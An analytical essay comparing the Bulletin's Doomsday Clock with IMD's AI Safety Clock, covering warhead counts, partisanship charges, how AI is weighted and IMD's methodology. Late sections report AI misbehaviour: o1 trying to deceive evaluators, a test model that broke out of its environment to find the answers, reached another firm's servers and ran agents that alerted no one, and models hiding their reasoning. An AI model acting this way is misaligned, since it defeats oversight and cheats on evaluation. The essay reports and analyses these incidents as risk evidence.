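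From the mid-1980s to 1995, the world's nuclear stockpile shrank and the Doomsday Clock moved away from midnight. Between 1995 and 2026, the clock moved back toward midnight, and its remaining time fell by nine-tenths, even though the number of warheads also fell by about two-thirds.

They also disagree early in the Cold War. *Five to*, a post on the military history blog Airminded, compares the clock's settings with the American and Soviet arsenals. In the 1950s, when the clock stood at two or three minutes to midnight, the Soviet Union had only a couple of hundred strategic warheads and would have had to get them past American air defences. It had more than a thousand by 1966 and about twice as many by 1969. A full-scale exchange therefore became possible in the 1960s, when the clock stood between seven and twelve minutes to midnight. The post concludes that the clock was either slow for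 most of the 1960s or fast in the 1950s. It also notes that the public did not know the true size of the arsenals at the time.

This comparison shows that the clock doesn't track the number of warheads. The clock could still be right, because the danger of nuclear war depends on both how likely a war is and how much it would destroy. The number of warheads mostly affects the destruction, and 12,000 are still enough for a catastrophe. The likelihood depends more on relations between governments, how many of them have nuclear weapons (now nine), and how quickly they can launch them.

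Launch readiness is therefore a better test than the total, but it doesn't support the clock's movements either. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Bulletin counted more than 7,000 American and Russian weapons ready to launch within 15 minutes. In 2007 Benios, also using the Bulletin's figures, put the number of launch-ready warheads at 2,000. The two counts may use different definitions, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall, and in the same years the clock moved from nine minutes to midnight to five. Someone who believes that nuclear danger rose must argue from politics, such as the spread of the bomb to new countries and the threat of terrorism. That argument may be right, but it makes the clock's setting depend heavily on judgement.

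The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has always been open about considering more than warhead totals. In 1988 it moved the clock from three minutes to midnight to six because of a treaty that, by its own account, left more than 95 percent of the superpowers' arsenals intact. The editors wrote that they were saluting a "change in direction". A treaty or a test explosion is a visible change of direction, but the slow dismantling of old warheads is not, and from 1995 to 2007 the clock never moved away from midnight even though the number of warheads fell by thousands. In *Tick, Tock, 2012*, the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2012) described the analysis behind past moves as "ripped from the headlines", and the warhead counts support his description.

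### The wider scope of 2007

In January 2007 the board moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight and took climate change into account for the first time. In its statement, reproduced in Resilience's *5 minutes to midnight*, the board called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire as those posed by nuclear weapons". It expected drastic harm within three to four decades to the habitats that human societies depend on.

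The clock now measures something different, which makes its record hard to compare over time. When statisticians add new goods to a price index, they usually calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that others can join the two series. The Bulletin announced only one setting in 2007, so nobody can say where the old, nuclear clock would stand today.

This matters most for comparisons with the Cold War. Adding a danger to the clock can only move the hands closer to midnight, if everything else stays the same. A setting of 85 seconds in 2026 could therefore reflect less nuclear danger than two minutes did in 1953, with climate change and the other threats making up the difference. That would be a fair answer to Chivers and Pinker, but the board has claimed more than a rise in the total danger. In 2020 it called the international security situation more dangerous than ever,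 "even at the height of the Cold War".

Climate danger also can't be reduced as quickly as nuclear danger. Two governments can take missiles off alert in a day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1991, and the danger falls at once, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. At the Bulletin's symposium in January 2012, Wellerstein heard speakers explain that every delay in cutting emissions makes the later task harder. The climate danger therefore grows even in a year when nothing changes, and the clock will tend to move forward unless the board gives credit for plans and promises, as it did in 2010 for the Copenhagen accord.

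The numbers fit this explanation. Before 2007, seven of the seventeen moves set the hand back, and since then only one in ten has. But the change of scope can't explain the whole shift, because at about the same time the Bulletin made the decision a yearly public event and relations between Washington and Moscow got much worse. The change of scope was also not entirely abrupt, since the board gave "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in national conduct as reasons to move the hand as early as 1980.

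### Republican and Democratic minutes

Conservative critics attribute the clock's moves to partisanship. Anton, who had served in national security posts under George W. Bush, wrote in *For Whom the (Nuclear) Clock Ticks* in January 2010 that the clock was reliable only in "its partisanship". He thought the hand measured how far a president followed the left's arms control agenda. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) attributes the latest setting to hostility toward President Trump. It argues that the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 made the world safer and should have moved the hands back.

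Benedict answered such charges in her 2015 FAQ for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She wrote that human survival is not a partisan cause, and that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. "Almost as often" was generous, since the hand had by then moved back eight times and forward thirteen. Her claim about presidents can be checked against the dates of all 27 moves.

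| President's party | Moves back | Moves forward | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 6 | 10 | 13 min 35 s away from midnight |
| Democratic | 2 | 9 | 19 min 10 s toward midnight |

Benedict could have put her case more strongly. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans, and the Bulletin's editors applauded Ronald Reagan by name in 1988, although they had long criticised his arms policy. Republicans held the presidency for slightly more than half of the period up to January 2026, and the clock moved toward midnight about once every four years under either party.

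A few moves are hard to assign to one party. The January 1981 move came in Jimmy Carter's last weeks, but its reasons included Reagan's election. The moves of January 2017 and January 2025 came days after Trump took office. Assigning all three to the other party would only change the forward moves from ten Republican and nine Democratic to nine and ten. Democrats could also be credited with the 1969 move back, since Lyndon Johnson signed the treaty that led to it. The moves back would then be five Republican and three Democratic.

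These totals rule out a crude bias against Republicans over the whole period, but they could hide a recent one, because every move back under a Republican president dates from 1991 or earlier. A January announcement mostly judges the year before, so we should count moves by the year judged. On that count, the board moved the clock forward for three of Donald Trump's five years and two of Joe Biden's four, and with so few decisions the difference means very little. The gap is wider if we count by who was in office at the announcement, with five forward moves in six announcements under Trump and one in four under Biden. The 2017 move is the best evidence for the critics, because the board cited Trump's words before he had been in office for a week.

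Some of the critics' examples don't fit the dates. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) complains that the hands did not move in 2016, under Barack Obama, although North Korea tested two nuclear weapons that year. But the second test came in September, and the board moved the clock forward at its next decision, in January 2017. Warrior Maven, a military news site, criticizes the 2002 move for ignoring a treaty in which Bush and Russia agreed to deep cuts in deployed warheads. The presidents signed that treaty in May, three months after the move, though Bush had announced the American cuts the previous autumn.

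Anton's best example is the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The clock moved back two minutes in 1972, when Richard Nixon signed the treaty, and forward two minutes in 2002, when George W. Bush was withdrawing the United States from it. Both presidents were Republicans, so the example shows a preference for a policy rather than a party.

In 2010 the nuclear strategist Keith Payne described that preference more exactly, writing that only nuclear testing and formal arms control seemed to affect the clock (quoted in Rühle 2017, *The Trouble with Doomsday*). "Only" is too strong, because the hand also moved for the revolutions of 1989. But five of the eight moves back followed major arms treaties, and new bombs or test explosions were among the reasons for six of the forward moves.

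Whether this is a bias depends on whether treaties make war less likely. Benedict assumed they do. Anton thought missile defences might save American lives, and The American Spectator makes a similar case for Golden Dome. Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, adds that knowing how a bomb works does not make a physicist an authority on deterrence. Counting moves by party cannot settle this dispute about strategy.

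Rühle's most specific charge is that the board moved the clock away from midnight in January 2010 because it expected great things from Obama, and so was encouraging a policy instead of analysing it. He exaggerates the move, which was one minute and not several, but the dates support him. In the statement carried by Physics Today's *Doomsday clock now at 6 minutes to midnight*, the board listed a new US-Russian treaty among the tasks still ahead. The two presidents did not sign that treaty, New START, until April, and it took effect in February 2011. Eleven months later the board moved the clock one minute closer to midnight because it saw too little progress on disarmament and climate change.

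## How much does AI count in the Doomsday Clock?

The Science and Security Board does not publish a figure for each threat, so outsiders cannot work out how much AI contributed to the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds, and the board's members may not know either. But its annual statements show which dangers from AI the members are concerned about, and these have changed a good deal since 2017. AI is now one of the main subjects, mostly as a technology that makes nuclear war, disease and false information more dangerous. The board writes much less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on its own.

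### From autonomous weapons to chatbots

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), only Bronson's covering letter used the words "artificial intelligence". She listed it with biology and the cyber realm as a field whose innovations might one day rival nuclear weapons and climate change as global problems. The board wrote about "autonomous machine systems", which included self-driving cars and weapons that decide to kill without human supervision. It thought these systems could endanger all of humanity "in coming decades" if governments failed to regulate them. In *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board asked countries to create institutions to deal with autonomous weapons and other misuses of new technology, again without mentioning AI by name.

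In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), the board called progress in AI "rapid and largely unmanaged". It was still most worried about autonomous weapons, and it wanted an international "cooperative system" to increase the benefits of AI and limit the harm. The statement's paragraph on AI has about ninety words out of more than 3,000, and the list of recommended actions at the end includes nothing on AI.

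In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), the board feared that deepfakes, fake recordings that are very hard to tell from real ones, would make misunderstandings and provocations more likely. That year's announcement also covered drones that attack without human supervision, according to The National's *Nuclear and climate threats push Doomsday Clock closer to midnight*. The Bulletin's *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) does not mention AI, although it runs to several thousand words and deals at length with false information on the internet.

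OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) still listed "Disruptive Technology" last among additional threats and didn't single out AI there. By January 2024, the board considered generative AI, which produces text and images, the most important development of the year in disruptive technology. In the Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it titled the section on disruptive technology "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch".

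By a rough word count, AI took up about two-thirds of the section on disruptive technologies in 2024 and 2025. Its share fell to a little over half in 2026, when the board gave more space to Golden Dome and to cuts in American research funding. In the short main statement, AI's share rose from about an eighth of the text in 2025 to about a sixth in 2026, almost as much as climate change received.

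Word counts are weak evidence of what influenced the board members, because a new danger needs more explanation than an old one. The Bulletin's publicity can also rank AI differently from the board's own text. The January 2025 press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), placed AI third among the clock's factors, after nuclear weapons and the climate crisis. The board's opening summary that day did not name AI and referred only to "a variety of emerging technologies". The board first named AI in the opening paragraph in 2026.

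### ChatGPT and the launch button

In 2024 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that "some respected experts" feared existential risks from further progress in AI, while others considered these fears speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. In 2025 the board itself called AI's potential to be an existential threat on its own "highly speculative", although it expected the dangers, "existential or otherwise", to increase with each generation of models.

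The board first argued in 2024 that AI is a physical threat only if something links it to devices that act on the world, because a program that only produces text cannot kill anyone. The board's example was connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button. It wrote that this would certainly endanger humanity, but that "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

The premise is true, but it does little to show that an existential threat from AI is unlikely, because almost any use of AI meets the condition. The same text describes a robot laboratory that used the output of language models to make new materials, so such links already existed. In 2025 the board also added a second kind of link, "to decisions that humans make about that world". That wording covers a general who believes a deepfake and a technician who follows a chatbot's instructions.

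In the launch-button example, the board chose to attribute all of the danger to the missiles. But if an AI system fired nuclear missiles, the catastrophe would require both the system and the missiles, and removing either would prevent it. The board's habit is understandable for an organisation that began by warning about the bomb, but it makes AI's share look small before anyone has estimated a risk.

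### The dangers of 2026

The main statement of January 2026 devotes one sentence to the danger from military AI, noting that the United States, Russia and China are all adopting it despite the risks. *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer accompanying text from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, distinguishes between military uses of AI. The board considers AI in logistics and planning "relatively benign", but it worries about AI in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive warnings and give orders, and most of all in nuclear command.

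The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that advise on it. The board doesn't find this reassuring, because a human may add little protection if they rely too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings they can't inspect. Stanislav Petrov overruled a computer's warning in 1983. An officer who had learned to trust the computer, and couldn't see how it had reached its conclusion, might not do the same. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had reported a year earlier that Russia was planning to put AI into its nuclear command systems.

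The board's second major concern is biology. In the main statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that AI could help design pathogens against which people have "no effective defenses". The accompanying text is more cautious and attributes the concern to "some researchers". It adds that the problem is hard to avoid because AI has become very good at predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, which is valuable for science. In 2025 the board observed that governments hesitated to restrict AI in biology because they feared missing such breakthroughs.

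AI also makes it easier to spread false information, which in the board's view weakens the public debate that societies need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The accompanying text notes, for example, that President Trump shared AI-generated videos announcing "medbeds", a supposed new form of health care from a conspiracy theory. The board adds that Russia and China have used deepfakes in their own campaigns and that many media platforms are moderating less.

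The board's tone changed most on government AI policy. In 2024 it welcomed several first steps towards regulation, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's planned rules, and the Bletchley Declaration, an AI safety agreement endorsed by 28 countries. In 2026 it criticised the Trump administration for revoking the order and wrote that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken its AI law.

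Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, eight days before the board announced the previous setting. The 2025 statement still listed the order among the encouraging steps, probably because the text was already finished. The board therefore counted the order as good news after it had been revoked, and didn't count the revocation as bad news until it made the first complaint a year later.

### AI that escapes human control

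In 2026, neither the main statement nor the section on disruptive technologies discusses AI systems escaping human control. Researchers who worry about this fear a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it or switch it off. The dangers the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes come from people misusing AI or trusting it too much. The board's stated worry about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is that they "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, which is a problem of unreliability more than of great capability.

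The board also dropped its 2025 sentence about AI as an existential threat on its own, and offered no new judgment. Yet the opening paragraph of the 2026 statement includes "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" in a list that ends with "other apocalyptic dangers". Two of the dangers in the statement could be apocalyptic: an AI-designed pathogen and a nuclear war that starts with bad advice from a machine. Both require people to make or keep a weapon, so neither is an example of how AI alone could be apocalyptic.

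The board therefore published no verdict on advanced AI, and neither people who fear that AI will escape human control nor people who dismiss that fear can cite the 85-second setting in support. The board's silence could mean that its members think the risk is small or that they could not agree about it. IMD's clock, by contrast, is specifically about AI that acts without human oversight. The Doomsday Clock's setting also dates from January 2026, so it takes no account of models released since then.

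### Dividing four seconds

The Doomsday Clock's moves don't match the amount of space each statement gave to AI. The clock did not move in 2021, when the statement no longer mentioned AI, or in 2024, when AI appeared in a heading. The largest move after 2020 was ten seconds in 2023, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributed "largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

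This doesn't prove that AI counts for nothing, since other things changed in the same years. In 2021, for example, the board thought the bad news alone might have justified moving the hands towards midnight, but it weighed that news against the election of Joe Biden. A danger can also keep the hands close to midnight without moving them. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Atomic scientists adjust ‘Doomsday Clock’ closer than ever to midnight* (2025), Holz named AI among the factors behind the 2025 setting but said these factors "were not new in 2024".

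AI's effect on the clock's current setting of 85 seconds to midnight is different from its effect on the latest four-second move. The first is how much farther from midnight the hands would be if AI did not exist. The second depends on what changed during 2025, and it could be more than four seconds, because the board published only the net change. If the members thought Trump's efforts to end the war in Ukraine justified moving the hands back two seconds, the bad news must have moved them forward six. AI could have accounted for one of those six seconds or for five.

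The board's view of AI makes it even harder to work out AI's share of the clock's setting. The board has long called false information a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes other dangers worse, and it treats AI in much the same way. There is a good case for this, since AI can't start a nuclear war in a world without nuclear weapons, and a deepfake is most dangerous when two governments already distrust each other. The approach also leads to practical advice. In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommended cooperation to stop people from using AI to create biological threats, and talks between the United States, Russia and China on military AI, especially in nuclear command. Neither recommendation is about slowing or testing the development of more capable models.

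But a multiplier has no natural share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war in a given year is 1 percent without AI in military command and 1.5 percent with it. Removing the AI would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while removing the nuclear weapons would lower it by the full 1.5. These contributions add up to 2 points, more than the total risk, because the half point that depends on both AI and nuclear weapons is counted twice.

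Game theorists handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could arrive. AI adds nothing if it arrives before nuclear weapons and 0.5 points if it arrives after them, so its share is 0.25 points. Nuclear weapons add 1 point if they come first and 1.5 if they come second, so their share is 1.25. The shares now add up to the total of 1.5 points.

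This method is fair to both factors and makes AI's share of the danger a sixth, but other methods are also reasonable. Nuclear weapons came first, and if the danger is assigned in that order, AI is responsible for the entire extra half point, which makes its share a third. Under the board's launch-button reasoning, AI's share is zero. All three methods start from the same chance of war. The board has not published the probabilities or said which method it prefers. Even if it did, AI's share could not be converted into seconds, because the clock shows only whether the danger is greater or smaller.

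People who think AI could destroy humanity by itself would reject the multiplier view as incomplete. Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't depend on AI setting off nuclear weapons. If the board accepted even a much smaller figure, AI would become a separate danger, as climate change did in 2007, and the members would have to decide how serious it is compared with the others.

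The board's two newest members, Herbert Lin and Jeffrey Lewis, may approach that question differently. The Hill's *Doomsday Clock freezes at 90 seconds to midnight* reported that in 2024, during his earlier term, Lin stressed AI's potential for "making the disinformation problem worse", which is the multiplier view. Because of his work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Lewis may have more to say about what AI systems could do themselves.

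## How does the AI Safety Clock turn evidence into minutes?

IMD's AI Safety Clock is concerned only with what AI systems could do by themselves. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, and Konstantinos Trantopoulos, a research fellow at the school, have signed most of its announcements, which come with long accounts of recent developments in AI. Their reasoning is clear from the definition of the danger to the evidence for it, but IMD has not explained how it converts that evidence into a number of minutes.

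### A sum or a product

IMD defines uncontrolled artificial general intelligence as a system that excels at cognitive tasks, adapts to new situations, carries out complex operations without supervision, and can act on the physical world. It therefore tracks AI along three dimensions. Sophistication is how well a system reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without human input, and execution is how much it can do outside the computer. IMD includes infrastructure, weapons and social networks under execution.

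IMD is most worried about these factors in combination. In its example, an AI system clever enough to find weaknesses in financial markets could exploit them without anyone knowing if it were also autonomous. Execution determines how much harm follows, and IMD considers even a very sophisticated and autonomous system a limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans.

This is a sensible way to think about the danger, and it affects how the scores should be combined. Suppose a panel gives AI nine out of ten for sophistication, nine for autonomy and one for execution. Adding the scores gives 19 out of 30, or 63 percent, which would be 22 minutes to midnight on IMD's one-hour dial. Multiplying them as fractions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) gives 8 percent, or 55 minutes to midnight. Multiplication fits IMD's argument much better, because one very low score keeps the whole risk low.

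But the clock's first setting is hard to reconcile with multiplication. At 29 minutes to midnight, the hand had covered 31 of the 60 minutes, or 52 percent of the dial. Three equal scores multiply to 52 percent only if each is about 80 percent. IMD (2025) later described autonomy in September 2024 as "early signs of agents" and execution as "limited physical-world impact". Few people would score either at 80 percent. If IMD added the scores instead, the combination had no effect beyond that of the separate scores. Most likely, IMD didn't calculate the setting from scores at all. It writes that it "aspire[s] to quantify" AI along the three dimensions, and it has never published a score for any of them.

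### Laws and company promises

Regulation is supposed to move the hand away from midnight. IMD tracks national laws, international agreements and AI companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It distinguishes voluntary guidelines from laws, but tracks them because legislators often borrow from them. For example, SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, referred to guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency.

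The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. IMD points out that the human may make mistakes or trust the system too much, and it wants lawmakers to be clearer about which human should step in and when.

IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) says the clock moves away from midnight each time someone puts meaningful guardrails in place. It says that the governor of California moved the clock closer to midnight by vetoing SB 1047, and that the AI Act helped to push it back. Neither effect is visible in the clock's record. The hand stayed at 29 minutes from the launch until December 2024, and the AI Act had come into force in August, before the clock existed. All four moves since the launch have been toward midnight. IMD may keep a private reading that goes up and down between announcements, or it may have meant only that such events count for or against safety when it next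 sets the clock.

### The dashboard and the experts

IMD's dashboard collects material from websites and news feeds, and its staff add desk research and expert reports. *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, the trade site Electronics Media's version of the launch announcement, instead describes the material as technologies and announcements from over 3,500 companies and governments.

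News is useful for noticing developments but a poor measure of danger. Companies announce what they want to sell, and many outlets report the same announcement. If a bank stops checking what its AI agents do, that may matter more for safety than a new chatbot, but journalists may never hear of it. IMD could correct for this, but it has not said whether the dashboard produces counts of articles, scores for each dimension or a reading list for the staff.

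IMD also describes the dashboard's information as real-time, but it has changed the clock's setting only four times in more than two years. People must therefore decide when enough has happened to move the clock and how far to move it.

IMD also has a good reason for consulting experts. It writes that research shows combining the assessments of people with different expertise improves accuracy, especially if they work independently. This is true of many estimates. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, their errors partly cancel out, and the average is often close to the true weight. But this would help the clock only if the experts were estimating the same quantity, and IMD has not defined what one minute measures. It also has not said how many experts it consults, who they are, what it asks them or how it combines their answers. The people it quoted in September 2025 to explain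 the clock's moves all worked at IMD, including the school's president, David Bach. IMD doubts whether there are any "true experts" on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and gives this as a reason to consult people from several disciplines.

These opinions complicate IMD's claim to be more rigorous than the experts whose predictions it calls speculative. IMD says it systematically analyses a collection of such predictions, so they are among the clock's inputs. When IMD explained why it moved the clock in December 2024, it devoted a whole section to statements of this kind. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both ran companies that were trying to build artificial general intelligence. Altman, of OpenAI, thought it was feasible within five years, and Amodei, of Anthropic, thought it could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

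The claim is fair if rigour means collecting evidence widely and sorting it under fixed headings. IMD does this more thoroughly than a scientist who names a percentage in an interview. It also avoids a common mistake by admitting that it cannot predict UAGI. But collecting evidence carefully doesn't make the final number rigorous, and without predictions IMD can't show that its method is better than another in the usual way, by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

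The December 2024 announcement ends with a paragraph headed "Methodology", which describes only the dashboard. That paragraph, the announcements of September 2025 and March 2026, and the clock's own page contain no formula, no weights for the three dimensions and no rule for how much evidence moves the clock by a minute. Next to the current setting, IMD promotes a white paper, *The AI Shift*, but describes it as an overview of AI developments from October 2025 to March 2026, not as an explanation of how the clock is set.

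At the launch, IMD said it expected to update its methodology regularly, but the numbers of websites and news feeds have not changed since. In its FAQ, IMD still lists SB 1047 among promising regulation and praises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. IMD has since reported in its announcements that the governor vetoed the bill and that Anthropic decided to replace the policy with nonbinding commitments.

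### From 29 minutes to 18

IMD has announced five settings.

| Date | Setting | Move | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 min | (start) | Rapid progress in language models; early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 min | 3 min forward | Open-source models; agents that operate computers; military partnerships |
| February 2025 | 24 min | 2 min forward | Cheap, powerful models such as DeepSeek; American deregulation; huge investments |
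| September 2025 | 20 min | 4 min forward | GPT-5; agents throughout large companies; AI weapons and robots |
| March 2026 | 18 min | 2 min forward | More capable agents and models; military AI; diverging regulation |

The clock's first setting, 29 minutes to midnight, may have come from a verbal description of risk. When IMD (2024) launched the clock, Wade said that the world was moving "from a time of medium risk to one of high risk". InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology magazine, reported that Wade distinguished low, medium, high and critical phases of risk. If each phase takes up a quarter of the hour, high risk begins at 30 minutes to midnight, and 29 minutes is just inside it. IMD has never published such boundaries, so this is a guess, but it explains the first setting better than any calculation from scores. Critical risk would then start at 15 minutes, three minutes from the current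 setting.

In December 2024 IMD moved the clock three minutes, which it called "a major bump" on a one-hour dial. Its main concern was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Anthropic had just released a feature that let its model move a cursor, click and type on a computer, and OpenAI was preparing an agent for online transactions. IMD also cited OpenAI's partnership with the arms maker Anduril and experiments in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to deceive its evaluators. The o1 result bears directly on whether people can keep control of AI. IMD also listed a retired general's appointment to OpenAI's board in June 2024, three months before IMD first set the clock.

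IMD's lists have a recurring problem with dates. In December 2024, IMD counted the deregulation it expected from Donald Trump, including the end of President Biden's executive order on AI. It listed deregulation again among its five reasons for the February 2025 move, after Trump had revoked the order. In March 2026, IMD included the revocation in its account of developments since October 2025, although Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

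The spread of AI agents also appears twice. In September 2025 IMD wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", citing, among other examples, Wells Fargo's introduction of agents throughout the bank. Six months later it used the same words to describe "the most defining shift" of the new period. Companies did deploy many more agents in those six months, but the move from experimentation to mainstream deployment can't have happened in both periods.

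IMD presents its lists as reasons for moving the hand, so if the same event helps to justify two or three moves, the clock can approach midnight even when little has changed. Repetition would be harmless if IMD assessed the whole state of AI afresh each time, because a danger that persists still belongs in the total.

### The evidence of March 2026

The March 2026 announcement is the most detailed, and it shows how loosely the evidence relates to the clock's subject. A simple test of relevance is whether a development makes an AI system more likely to act without human oversight and do great harm.

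The military evidence passes most clearly. In late February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions on military use, and threatened to end the company's contract. Amodei refused because he thought AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to put its model on classified military networks without usage restrictions. In Ukraine, AI navigation had raised the share of drone strikes that succeeded from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A drone that navigates itself to a target is autonomous in only a narrow sense, but it lets AI act directly on the physical world, which a chatbot cannot do.

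IMD also cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put leading AI models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The result is a good reason not to give such a model command of real weapons, but it is much weaker evidence of whether anyone will, since Payne's simulation gave the models that power from the start.

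The evidence on agents is mixed. Microsoft put agents in the Windows taskbar, and GitHub, a platform for programmers, let users run several coding agents at once, so more people were handing tasks to AI. But one of the Microsoft products IMD lists ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach, so it was an example of control as well as autonomy. Anthropic found that its models could sometimes detect thoughts that researchers had planted in them, which is more relevant to UAGI than either product. IMD fears that a model able to monitor itself might also learn to hide its reasoning.

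Chips are a less direct case. More computing power helps companies train more capable models, and IMD has listed chips among the clock's drivers since the launch. But the chip news in the announcement is mixed. Meta agreed to buy chips worth more than $100 billion from AMD, while the White House stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and approved exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If more chips mean more danger, the block on sales to China should count toward safety. IMD reasonably treats all of it as evidence of an arms race, though other interpretations are possible.

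The layoffs have the weakest connection to a loss of human control over AI. Block, a payments company, cut more than 4,000 jobs and cited AI, and Amazon eliminated 14,000 middle-management positions. IMD also cites a United Nations finding that 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide are at the highest risk of automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. But an AI system can take over someone's job while remaining under complete human control. Having fewer managers could mean that a company has fewer people to supervise its AI, but IMD doesn't make that argument. The version of the launch announcement published by Electronics Media lists "job replacement" among the things that push the clock toward midnight, while IMD's own version lists autonomous agents and robotics instead.

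The announcement also reports that a start-up had released a language model whose output users can trace back to the training data, NIST had begun work on standards for agents, and the EU had started to enforce the AI Act. The EU's enforcement was the best regulatory news, but IMD notes that the Act exempts military systems, the subject of the most worrying evidence. IMD doesn't say how many minutes the clock would have moved without the good news, or without the layoffs.

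### Signals for the next move

IMD ended the March announcement by describing what might move the hand next, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists rarely does. It expected the next move to depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed "certain thresholds". Signs of this would include fully autonomous agents that work continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, and leading models that plan strategically over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. IMD also pointed to the growing role of AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure, and asked whether oversight could develop as fast as the technology.

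An incident at OpenAI comes close to the signal about coordination. Tang wrote in July 2026 that a model the company was testing broke out of the test environment to look for the answers and gained access to another AI firm's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none alerted a human. The agents also gained access to a second organisation without permission, which is part of what IMD meant by autonomous work across organisations. However, they were cheating on a test rather than running a business month after month, and stealing the answers does not require long-term strategy.

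The news about oversight was mixed. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling on the American government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to keeping outside evaluators permanently on site, and Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for slower development, but that critics doubted whether the industry would adopt broader safety measures. Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) reported that President Trump resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. On IMD's principles, the pledges should move the hand back a little and Trump's resistance should move it forward.

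IMD has done neither. By early December 2026 the clock had stood at 18 minutes for nearly nine months, longer than at any earlier setting. IMD may have decided that the good and bad news cancelled out, or that the incident at OpenAI fell short of its thresholds, or it may not have made a new assessment. The Bulletin announces a decision every January even when it leaves the hands in place, so the public knows that the board chose not to move them. IMD promised only to update its clock regularly "or as developments necessitate", and has announced a setting only when it moved the hand, so the public can't tell whether it has reassessed the risk since.

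### Midnight in September 2028

If the clock kept moving at the pace of its first 18 months, about one minute every seven weeks, it would reach midnight around September 2028. People naturally extend trends this way, but IMD has never given such a date, and the extrapolation is flawed.

The projected date of midnight depends heavily on which months are used to calculate the clock's pace. In its first five months the clock moved one minute a month, and at that pace midnight would come in September 2027. In the six months before March 2026 it moved only two minutes, and at that slower pace midnight would come in September 2030.

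The calculation also gives perverse results. In September 2025 the clock had moved nine minutes in a year and had 20 left, so a straight-line projection put midnight in about December 2027. IMD then moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight to announce that the danger had grown, but because this was slower than the earlier pace, the projected date moved nine months later. The date also gets later the longer IMD leaves the clock unchanged. Repeating the calculation in December 2026, counting the months without a move, puts midnight in the middle of 2030.

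IMD misread its own trend in a similar way. In September 2025 it took the clock's nine-minute move in its first year as a sign of the "accelerating pace of risk escalation". But the clock had moved five minutes in the first five months and four in the next seven. If a minute always stood for the same amount of risk, the escalation had slowed.

On an ordinal scale, though, a minute need not stand for the same amount of risk each time. IMD moved its clock two minutes in February 2025 for DeepSeek, deregulation, investment, new agents and the companies' turn away from safety. It moved the clock another two minutes in March 2026 for a much longer list of developments. IMD has never claimed that the two lists were equally dangerous, and it has no unit for comparing them.

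A straight line also assumes that the remaining progress toward midnight will be like the progress so far. IMD's own argument about combination makes this doubtful. If a system becomes dangerous only when it has all the necessary abilities, the last one might come from a single discovery, and the clock would have to jump from 18 minutes to zero. That last ability might also take decades to develop, while the hand stood still close to midnight.

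### A business school as keeper

The Bulletin has published on nuclear danger since 1945, whereas IMD teaches executives, and many of its courses are about how to use AI. IMD advertises its "Digital Transformation and AI programs" below the explanation of the AI Safety Clock on its website. Wade directs several of the school's courses, including Leading Digital and AI Transformation.

The September 2025 announcement of the clock's biggest move quoted Misiek Piskorski, IMD's dean of executive education, as saying that the stakes had risen dramatically and that leaders therefore "must be AI-literate" to deploy AI responsibly. He may well be right, but his department sells AI-literacy training to leaders.

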